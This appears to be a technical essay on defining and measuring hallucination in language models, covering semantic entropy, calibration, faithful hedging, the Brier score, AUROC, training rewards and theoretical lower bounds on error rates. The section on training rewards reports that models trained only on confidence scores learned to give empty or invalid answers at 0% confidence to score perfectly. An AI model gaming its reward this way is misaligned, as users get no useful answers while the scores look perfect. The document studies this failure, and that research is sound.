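In the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, complains that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error. In the accompanying *Nature* paper of the same title, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out one kind, which they call confabulation, where a claim is "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers a program uses to choose among likely words. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

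In another example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose for detecting confabulations, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
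3. The entropy of the groups gives the score. In the simpler of two versions, with $p_j$ as the share of answers in group $j$,

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

If all ten answers agree, the score is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it works on questions nobody has answered yet.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, from trivia to biology. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Some mistakes came from the grouping step. For example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method flagged a correct answer because it put the two in different groups.

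A more basic limit of semantic entropy is that it can miss errors a model repeats. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer ten times and score 0. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition because they have a different cause, but that doesn't make them less serious. In a news release from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

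Calibration error can detect these stable errors because it compares confidence with an answer key. If a model gives 100 false answers at 95% confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on those answers is 95 points, however consistently it repeats them. Neither measure would detect a false answer that a model repeats but reports 0% confidence in.

"Confabulation" has an older meaning in neurology. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a book chapter by Gilboa and Moscovitch that describes it as "honest lying", in which patients are unaware that what they say is false. Model A would not fit that description well, because it marks its own answers as false.

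### Conflict with a reference account of the world

People may disagree about which facts an answer should match. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would call it true.

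Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference account of the world, which parts of it the model can see, and which source wins when sources conflict. An output $y$ in response to an input $x$ then hallucinates if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard:

$$\text{there is a claim } c \in C(y) \text{ with } T(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output, and $T$ labels each claim true, false or unknown.

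Whether Model A hallucinates depends on what counts as its claim. Liu and colleagues want to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". They treat a statement such as "X is 70% likely to be true" as a claim about probability, which can itself be false. If Model A's claim is its answer, it hallucinates every time, but if the claim is "this answer has a 0% chance of being true", it is correct every time. Under the second reading, Model B makes a false claim every time, because it assigns a 0% chance to true answers.

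This second reading is hard to extend to percentages between 0% and 100%, because one can't tell from a single answer whether 70% was the correct probability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged and probabilistic claims may need separate rules.

Liu and colleagues also reply to the view, which they attribute to Kalai and colleagues among others, that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem. In their example, an AI agent has to submit a form on a web page, but its internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent might report that it is unsure how to proceed, which would avoid a false statement but still fail the task. The example shows that calibration does not supply missing knowledge, but Liu and colleagues accept that the agent did not hallucinate. The view they are answering also concerns when a model should abstain, so their reply does not settle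 whether calibration error can measure hallucination.

### Verdicts on the two models

| Definition of hallucination | Does Model A hallucinate? (false answers, 0% confidence) | Does Model B hallucinate? (true answers, 0% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible falsehood | Always | Never |
| Confident error | Never | Never |
| Arbitrary false answer (confabulation) | Only if its answers change on repetition | Never |
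| Conflict with a reference account, judging the answer alone | Always | Never |
| Conflict with a reference account, judging the stated probability | Never | Always |

Calibration error is 0% for Model A and 100% for Model B. Only the last row ranks the models in the same order, and it counts Model B's true answers as hallucinations because of the confidence percentages given with them, which is not how most people use the word.

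If only confident errors count as hallucinations, the first counterexample no longer holds, but the second still does. Model A does not hallucinate under this definition, so its perfect score is appropriate. Model B still gets the worst possible score, even though none of its answers contains a false statement. Counting only overconfidence would give the right result for both models under this definition, but it would still be unclear how much a model must hedge a false answer for it not to count as a hallucination.

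### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", rather than calibration, as the goal for hedging. This means that the wording of an answer should match how consistently the model would give that answer if asked again. A model should say "I am confident" when it would probably repeat the answer and "I am uncertain" when it might well contradict it.

To measure this, they ask the model the same question repeatedly. For an assertion $a$, let $r(a)$ be the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. Let $d(a)$ be the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by its wording. In practice, another language model estimates this. For a response with one assertion,

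$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |d(a) - r(a)|,$$

and for a longer response the gaps are averaged first.

Suppose a model gives 1961 as Barack Obama's birth year, and six of ten repeated answers agree while four contradict it, so $r = 0.6$. If the model writes "I think it was 1961" and readers take that to mean a 60% chance, its faithfulness is 1. If it writes "1961" with no hedge and readers take that as certain, its faithfulness is 0.6. Neither score depends on the true birth year.

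Calibration, by contrast, depends on whether the answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When asked repeatedly, it gives the same answer every time on 50 of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the other 50. If it says "I'm 60% sure" for every answer, its calibration error is zero. But its faithfulness is 0.6 on every question, because its stated confidence is 40 points below its consistency on the first 50 and 40 points above it on the rest. The user also can't tell from the hedge which answers are more likely to be right.

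Suppose the model instead says "100% sure" for the consistent answers and "20% sure" for the others. Its faithfulness rises to 1. But if 40 of the 50 consistent answers (80%) and 20 of the 50 others (40%) are right, the stated confidence is off by 20 points in each group, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 20 points. The new percentages are less accurate as probabilities, but they now help a user decide which answers to trust.

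Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than perfect knowledge of which answers are true, because it depends only on what is inside the model. They acknowledge that models may learn to imitate it, for example by hedging whenever something obscure appears in a question. Even a perfectly faithful model can make what they call "honest mistakes", where it consistently gives a false answer in confident wording. These mistakes still count as hallucinations under the confident-error definition, and they think only more knowledge can remove them.

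Current models do poorly by this standard. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the score that gives equal weight to every level of consistency. They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its consistency. Their formula does give 0.5 to a model that states everything as certain, but it gives 0.75 to one that hedges every answer at 50%, because the average gap is then 0.25. So a model can get a good score through uniform hedging, which faithful uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

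*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Eikema and colleagues, who found that models used hedging words inconsistently. They developed a training method that made the hedges more reliable.

### How people respond to hedges

Defining hallucination as confident error is more persuasive if people treat hedged answers with caution. Yona and colleagues expect honest hedging to make models more trustworthy, while Kalai and colleagues worry that users will disregard warnings. Some experimental evidence supports each view.

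*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in final form in 2025, reports experiments with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple choice, on academic and professional subjects, or short trivia questions.

In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 59–60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The models' ordinary wording therefore failed to convey much of the available information about which answers to trust.

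The other 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. They were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* shows that matching a model's wording to its internal probability could help people judge its answers. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so no participant used a model whose hedges consistently matched its internal probabilities.

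Estimating the chance that an answer is right is also easier than deciding how to act on that estimate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges change people's decisions. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Those who saw answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept the system's false answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's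 not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The hedges in this experiment appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they could not have helped by marking the false ones. They probably made people more careful in general. The result supports hedging, but it does not test faithful uncertainty, which would put the hedges on particular answers.

An uncertainty score for the whole response, shown as a percentage, did not help people in a similar experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 participants in four groups of 48 answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants agreed with the wrong answers 51.7% of the time without any uncertainty information and 55.1% of the time with the score. Their accuracy was 65.7% without the score and 61.7% with it. Neither difference was statistically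 significant.

That result is weak evidence that people ignore percentages. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also used the model's own scores without selecting them for quality, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. People who relied on a misleading score would have made worse decisions.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some people accepted false answers that carried ordinary hedges such as "I'm not sure". If those hedges count as suitable qualification, the confident-error definition would not count the answers as hallucinations, even though they misled people. The experiment does not show how people would treat an answer marked 0%, which is a much stronger warning.

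## Why good calibration does not separate true answers from false ones

Hedging or abstaining helps most when the answer is false. To do this mainly on false answers, a model must have lower confidence in them than in its true ones. Researchers call this property discrimination, and a perfectly calibrated model can lack it.

### Two calibrated models

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model C gives every answer 60% confidence. Model D gives 60 answers 90% confidence, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 answers 15% confidence, and 6 are right. Confidence matches accuracy at every level, so both models have zero calibration error, even though each gives 40 false answers.

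Now let each model withhold any answer with confidence below 50%.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, before → after | 60 → 60 | 60 → 54 |
| False answers, before → after | 40 → 40 | 40 → 6 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 40 |

Model D withholds 34 false answers but also 6 correct ones. A different threshold wouldn't help Model C, because any one above 60% makes it withhold all its answers.

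The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one false answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, and by convention a tie counts as half a win. Every draw from Model C is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Model D has 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them, and 528 are ties, so

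$$\mathrm{AUROC}_D = \frac{1836 + 528/2}{2400} = 0.875.$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model D's confidences were 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 15%, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but its calibration error would be about 39 points.

Good calibration with poor discrimination also occurs in practice. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting hallucinations, semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error, at 8.3% after a correction to its scores. Its AUROC was 0.527, so its scores barely separated hallucinations from other outputs.

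### The Brier score and its three parts

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score distinguishes the two models. With $c_i$ as the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is false,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. For the two models,

$$\mathrm{BS}_C = 0.6\cdot 0.4^2 + 0.4\cdot 0.6^2 = 0.24,$$

$$\mathrm{BS}_D = \frac{54\cdot 0.1^2 + 6\cdot 0.9^2 + 6\cdot 0.85^2 + 34\cdot 0.15^2}{100} = 0.105.$$

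In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. Put answers with the same confidence into one group. Group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $p_k$. The average squared difference within the group is

$$p_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-p_k)\,c_k^2 = (c_k-p_k)^2 + p_k(1-p_k).$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second would remain even if the confidence were exactly right, because the group mixes true and false answers. Averaging over the groups, with $a$ as the overall accuracy, gives Murphy's decomposition:

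$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error when the groups are used as bins, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs from group to group. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

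| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model D | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.105 |

The whole difference between the models is in resolution, which calibration error leaves out.

The uncertainty term is also a benchmark, since it equals the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should score below it. Model C's score only equals it. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse. It got 55.3% of its answers right, so stating 55% confidence every time would have scored about 0.247, but it scored 0.367.

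The Brier score doesn't measure false answers either. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, although 24.0% of Claude's answers were wrong and only 17.3% of Gemini's. Claude made up for its extra errors with more informative confidence, which put its score about 0.079 below its uncertainty term, compared with about 0.040 for Gemini.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution does not measure whether the higher percentages go to the answers that are more often right. Suppose Model D swapped its labels, giving 15% to the answers that are mostly right and 90% to those that are mostly wrong. Anyone who trusted the percentages would then pick the wrong group. Model D's AUROC would fall to 0.125 and its Brier score would rise to about 0.67, but its resolution would still be 0.135 because the groups would be as different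 as before.

### Recalibration after the answer is fixed

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely. One method, histogram binning, tests the model on questions with known answers, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, and computes the accuracy of each bin. It then replaces the confidence of each new answer with the accuracy of the bin it falls in. If an overconfident version of Model C always says 95% and is right 60% of the time, the method turns every 95% into 60%. The model's calibration error falls from 35 points to zero, but it still gives 40 false answers in 100.

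Temperature scaling works on the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for option $k$, the new confidence in the chosen option is

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a single number, the temperature, that researchers fit on a separate set of examples. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so the choice of option stays the same. Guo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% in this way without affecting its accuracy. In their tests histogram binning sometimes changed which option a classifier chose, because it adjusted the probability of every option separately. That can't happen when the method adjusts one percentage beside a finished answer.

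"Temperature" is also the name of a setting for generating text, which is easy to confuse with the temperature used in recalibration because the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model gives one possible next word a probability of 80% and another 20%. A temperature of 2 changes these to 67% and 33%. During generation, the second word then appears a third of the time instead of a fifth, so the answer can change. In recalibration, the model has already chosen the first word, so only its confidence changes, from 80% to 67%.

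Recalibration also usually has little effect on discrimination. Any adjustment that keeps the confidences in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), which tests medical image models, several recalibration methods reduced calibration error by 54–77%, while AUROC changed by about 0.001 on average. Histogram binning can change the order if a high-confidence bin has low accuracy. It would correct the order in the version of Model D with swapped labels, whose two groups already differ in accuracy, but it could not help Model C, which has only one group.

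In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for right answers only. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it got 12.4% right and had a calibration error of 88%. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to give new confidence scores for the same answers. Calibration error fell to 12%, but 87.6% of the answers were still false. The probe's AUROC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence scores were almost useless for finding the right answers.

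A model with uniformly high confidence can look well calibrated on easy questions without recalibration, as o1 did on GSM8K. The same Qwen model always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, which happened to match its accuracy of about 90% on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

Recalibration still has a practical use when a model discriminates well. Suppose Model D stated 99% and 70% instead of 90% and 15%. A rule that withholds answers below 50% would then withhold nothing. After recalibration, the same rule would withhold 40 answers, 34 of them false. A threshold of 80% on the percentages before recalibration would have withheld the same answers, but recalibration makes it easier to know where to put the threshold. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) recommend scoring a finished answer, recalibrating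 the score, and then applying a threshold suited to the risk.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The Brier score and AUROC can't serve as measures of hallucination either. Model A gets a perfect Brier score of 0 because it gives its false answers 0% confidence. AUROC compares the confidence of right and false answers, so it is undefined for Model A, which has no right answers. Even when AUROC is defined, it can be 1 for a model with 99 false answers and one right answer, provided the right one has the highest confidence.

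A natural remedy is to add credit for being right. Damani and colleagues do this in a reward for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each. With $v = 1$ for a right answer, $v = 0$ for a false one, and stated confidence $q$, the reward is

$$R = v - (q - v)^2 = 2qv - q^2 .$$

At $q = 0$, the reward is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Model A therefore gets the same total as Model B, which is always right but also reports 0% confidence.

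The tie has a sensible explanation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward by imagining users with different tolerances for risk. A user with threshold $t$ sees an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$. A right answer that the user sees earns 1, a false one costs 1, and a withheld answer earns $2t-1$, which is more when the user is more cautious. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is

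$$\int_0^q (2v-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qv - q^2 .$$

An answer with 0% confidence stays hidden at every threshold above zero, so whether it is true does not affect the reward. Models A and B receive the same reward, on the assumption that users never see their answers. They would score differently on a benchmark that counts the answers a model actually gives.

The formula works well as a training reward. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$, which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. Model B could raise its reward from 0 to 1 just by reporting 100% confidence.

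But even among honest models, a higher reward doesn't always mean fewer false answers. Model D gives 40 false answers in 100 and has an average reward of 0.495. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence gives only 30, yet its average reward is slightly lower, at 0.49. Someone who defines hallucination as confident error might accept this ranking, since 34 of Model D's false answers have only 15% confidence, but someone who counts every plausible falsehood would not.

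Damani and colleagues also tested training without the credit for right answers. They continued training the Qwen model, which had already been trained on right answers, with the Brier score as the only reward. In a second version, they applied that reward only to the part of the response where the model assesses its confidence. The table compares the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

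| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Then Brier score only, whole response | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | undefined |
| Then Brier score only, confidence part | 62.0% | 8% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Right answers and Brier score together | 62.1% | 3% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This is the closest that training came to producing Model A here, although an empty answer isn't a plausible falsehood. The result confirms that a developer who optimises only a confidence score can get a perfect score from a useless model.

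In the other rows, calibration improved but the share of false answers did not fall. The combined reward cut calibration error from 37% to 3%, while the share of false answers went from 37.0% to 37.9%. Discrimination improved only somewhat. At 62.1% accuracy the uncertainty term is about 0.235, and the Brier score of 0.21 is only about 10% lower. The version in which only the confidence part was trained did no better than a model that always gives 62% as its confidence.

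The choice of scoring rule matters too. A common alternative to the Brier score, the logarithmic score, has no limit on its penalties. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

With the logarithmic score, the highest expected reward is 0 for an answer that is certain to be false, but negative for any uncertain answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a toy task where a model had to guess the next of five possible outcomes, Damani and colleagues found that the model trained with this reward learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which the instructions had offered as a way to abstain. On HotpotQA, the same reward did not lead to this behavior, and the model got 59.5% right, so the risk depends on the task.

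### The cost of withholding false answers

Yona and colleagues estimate how many right answers a calibrated model would have to withhold to avoid most of its false ones. They simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were false. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution weighted towards high values and scores for false answers from one weighted towards low values, with considerable overlap between the two. They then recalibrated the scores until calibration error was about 1.4%, so that any remaining difficulty in telling right answers from false ones came from the overlap. The recalibrated scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.71.

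Raising the threshold for answering until false answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions also discarded 52% of the right answers. Per 100 questions, the model went from 75 right and 25 false answers to about 36 right and 5 false, and withheld the remaining 59. About 12% of the answers it still gave were false.

| AUROC | Right answers lost in cutting false answers from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
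| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

The exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated distributions as well as on AUROC. Suppose there are 75 right and 25 false answers. If half the false answers have lower confidence than everything else, and confidence is uninformative about the rest, AUROC is 0.75, and getting down to 5 false answers means discarding 60% of the right ones. If instead half the right answers have higher confidence than everything else, and confidence is uninformative about the rest, AUROC is again 0.75, but getting down to 5 false answers discards 40% of the right ones. Yona and colleagues therefore prefer the whole trade-off curve to AUROC alone.

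An experiment with real models found losses of a similar size. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in an answer. The AUROC of this measure ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six open models. They then trained each model to say "I'm not sure" on the kind of question where its confidence had been low. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest AUROC, the share of its answers that were false fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but it answered only 38% of the questions. If it originally answered all of them, it went from about 56 right and 44 false answers per 100 questions to about 32 right and 6 false, losing more than two fifths of its right answers. Asaria and colleagues identify confident false answers as the main remaining problem, because a confidence threshold does not filter them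 out.

### How well models discriminate

Yona and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that AUROC on factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. The earlier results include Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68–0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies.

Newer models do not clearly score outside this range. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.81, Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.79, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.77 and GPT-5.4 had 0.65. Multiple-choice tests probably lower these figures somewhat, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer with low confidence.

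One reply is that models contain better information about truth than their stated confidence or word probabilities show, and that better probes could extract it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) supports this. On long texts, linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.85, and probes trained together with a small set of extra weights in the model exceeded 0.89, compared with 0.60–0.74 for entropy and semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, plain entropy reached 0.94 for one of two models, and the probes did better. These scores are close to the level at which the simulated loss becomes small.

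Yona and colleagues consider the search for better probes worthwhile but doubt that it will solve the problem. A solution would require an internal marker of truth that works even for rare facts, and they point out that probes often generalise poorly to new kinds of questions. For example, Damani and colleagues' linear probe, trained on HotpotQA, had an AUROC of 0.47 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than chance. This result is weak evidence about the best probes, because it comes from a simple probe on one small model. The combined reward generalised better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on SimpleQA.

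## Why a calibrated base model produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) is about base models, which developers have trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to be helpful or truthful. A base model gives a probability to every possible text. In the paper, a base model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often such texts occur in the language it learned from. This definition doesn't involve asking the model how confident it is, so the paper's title does not imply that a model with a lower calibration error would hallucinate more.

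Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", because people do write such sentences. But a program that composes such sentences from scratch will almost always write false ones, since most combinations of person, food and place never happened. Developers train base models to predict text, but people use them to generate it.

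### Facts that appear once

The argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't derive from a rule. It doesn't apply to statements like 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

A training set might contain ten birthday notices: five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for two obscure people. If someone removes a notice at random, the chance that its birthday appears nowhere else in the data is 2 in 10. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates how often the next example would contain a new fact (the Good–Turing estimate). A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to facts missing from its training data. It can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so it spreads the probability over all of them, and most are false.

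Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{\mathrm{MF}} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and $\widehat{\mathrm{MF}}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. To calculate the miscalibration term, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them and compare that probability with the average true frequency in each group. They assume that the training data contain no falsehoods and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

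If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of its lunch reports. Titles of research articles usually appear in several places, so the bound does not explain why a model would invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent them for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

The bound is not useful for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right date, which makes the third term alone 300/364, or 82%.

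### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues later found a more general bound that does apply to birthdays. They compare generating text with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ members. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts. The base model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(\mathcal E)$, is the probability that it generates an error.

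Any base model can also serve as a classifier. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of texts to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The classifier calls a text valid if it belongs to $\mathcal A$. Its test consists half of texts drawn from $p$ and half of errors drawn uniformly from $\mathcal E$, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share it gets wrong. Finally,

$$\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|$$

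compares how often the model generates a text from $\mathcal A$ with how often the training distribution does. The bound is

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta .$$

The proof is short. The classifier makes two kinds of mistakes: it rejects valid texts outside $\mathcal A$ and accepts errors inside it. Each half of the test counts for one half, so

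$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = \bigl(1 - p(\mathcal A)\bigr) + \frac{|\mathcal A \cap \mathcal E|}{|\mathcal E|}.$$

Every error in $\mathcal A$ has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the last term is at most $\hat p(\mathcal A \cap \mathcal E)$, the probability that the model generates one of them. By the definition of $\delta$, the first term is at most $1 - \hat p(\mathcal A) + \delta$. The quantity $1 - \hat p(\mathcal A)$ is the probability that the model generates something outside $\mathcal A$, either an error or a valid text. The valid texts there have a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$ each, so at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ together. Adding everything up gives

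$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \le \mathrm{err} + \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} + \delta ,$$

which is the bound in another order. It also holds for a model that answers questions, if $|\mathcal V|$ is the largest number of valid responses to any question and $|\mathcal E|$ the smallest number of false ones.

Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people the model has never read about, and it knows all the other birthdays. For each person it hasn't read about, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 10%. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Since $\delta$ is zero here, the bound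 gives an error rate of at least 19.5%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Why training keeps δ small

Developers train base models to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln \hat p(x)$ over training texts $x$. To see what this does to $\delta$, multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. The loss becomes

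$$L(s) = L(1) - p(\mathcal A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(\mathcal A) + 1 - \hat p(\mathcal A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)$. The size of that slope is $\delta$. If a model generates texts from $\mathcal A$ 90% of the time and they make up only 80% of the training distribution, a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. Training that can make such simple adjustments will therefore tend to bring $\delta$ close to zero.

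This is a weak requirement because $\delta$ compares the probabilities at a single threshold, whereas calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense requires a match at every level of probability.

### Ten million birthdays

In practice nobody knows exactly which facts a model will be unable to judge, but it is possible to count facts in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

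$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of false answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Take ten million training examples, of which two million give a birthday that appears only once. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^7}{\sqrt{10^7}} - \delta \approx 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.042 - \delta \approx 0.153 - \delta .$$

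A base model with a small $\delta$ must therefore give a false date at least about 15% of the time. This bound is informative only with a lot of data. With 100,000 examples, the $\sqrt N$ term would be about 33% and the bound would fall below zero.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the singleton rate, the share of facts seen once, is close to the best possible lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate. In this example, some calibrated models have an error rate of at most about 20.4%, so calibration doesn't require an error rate much higher than the singleton rate.

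### Two more counterexamples

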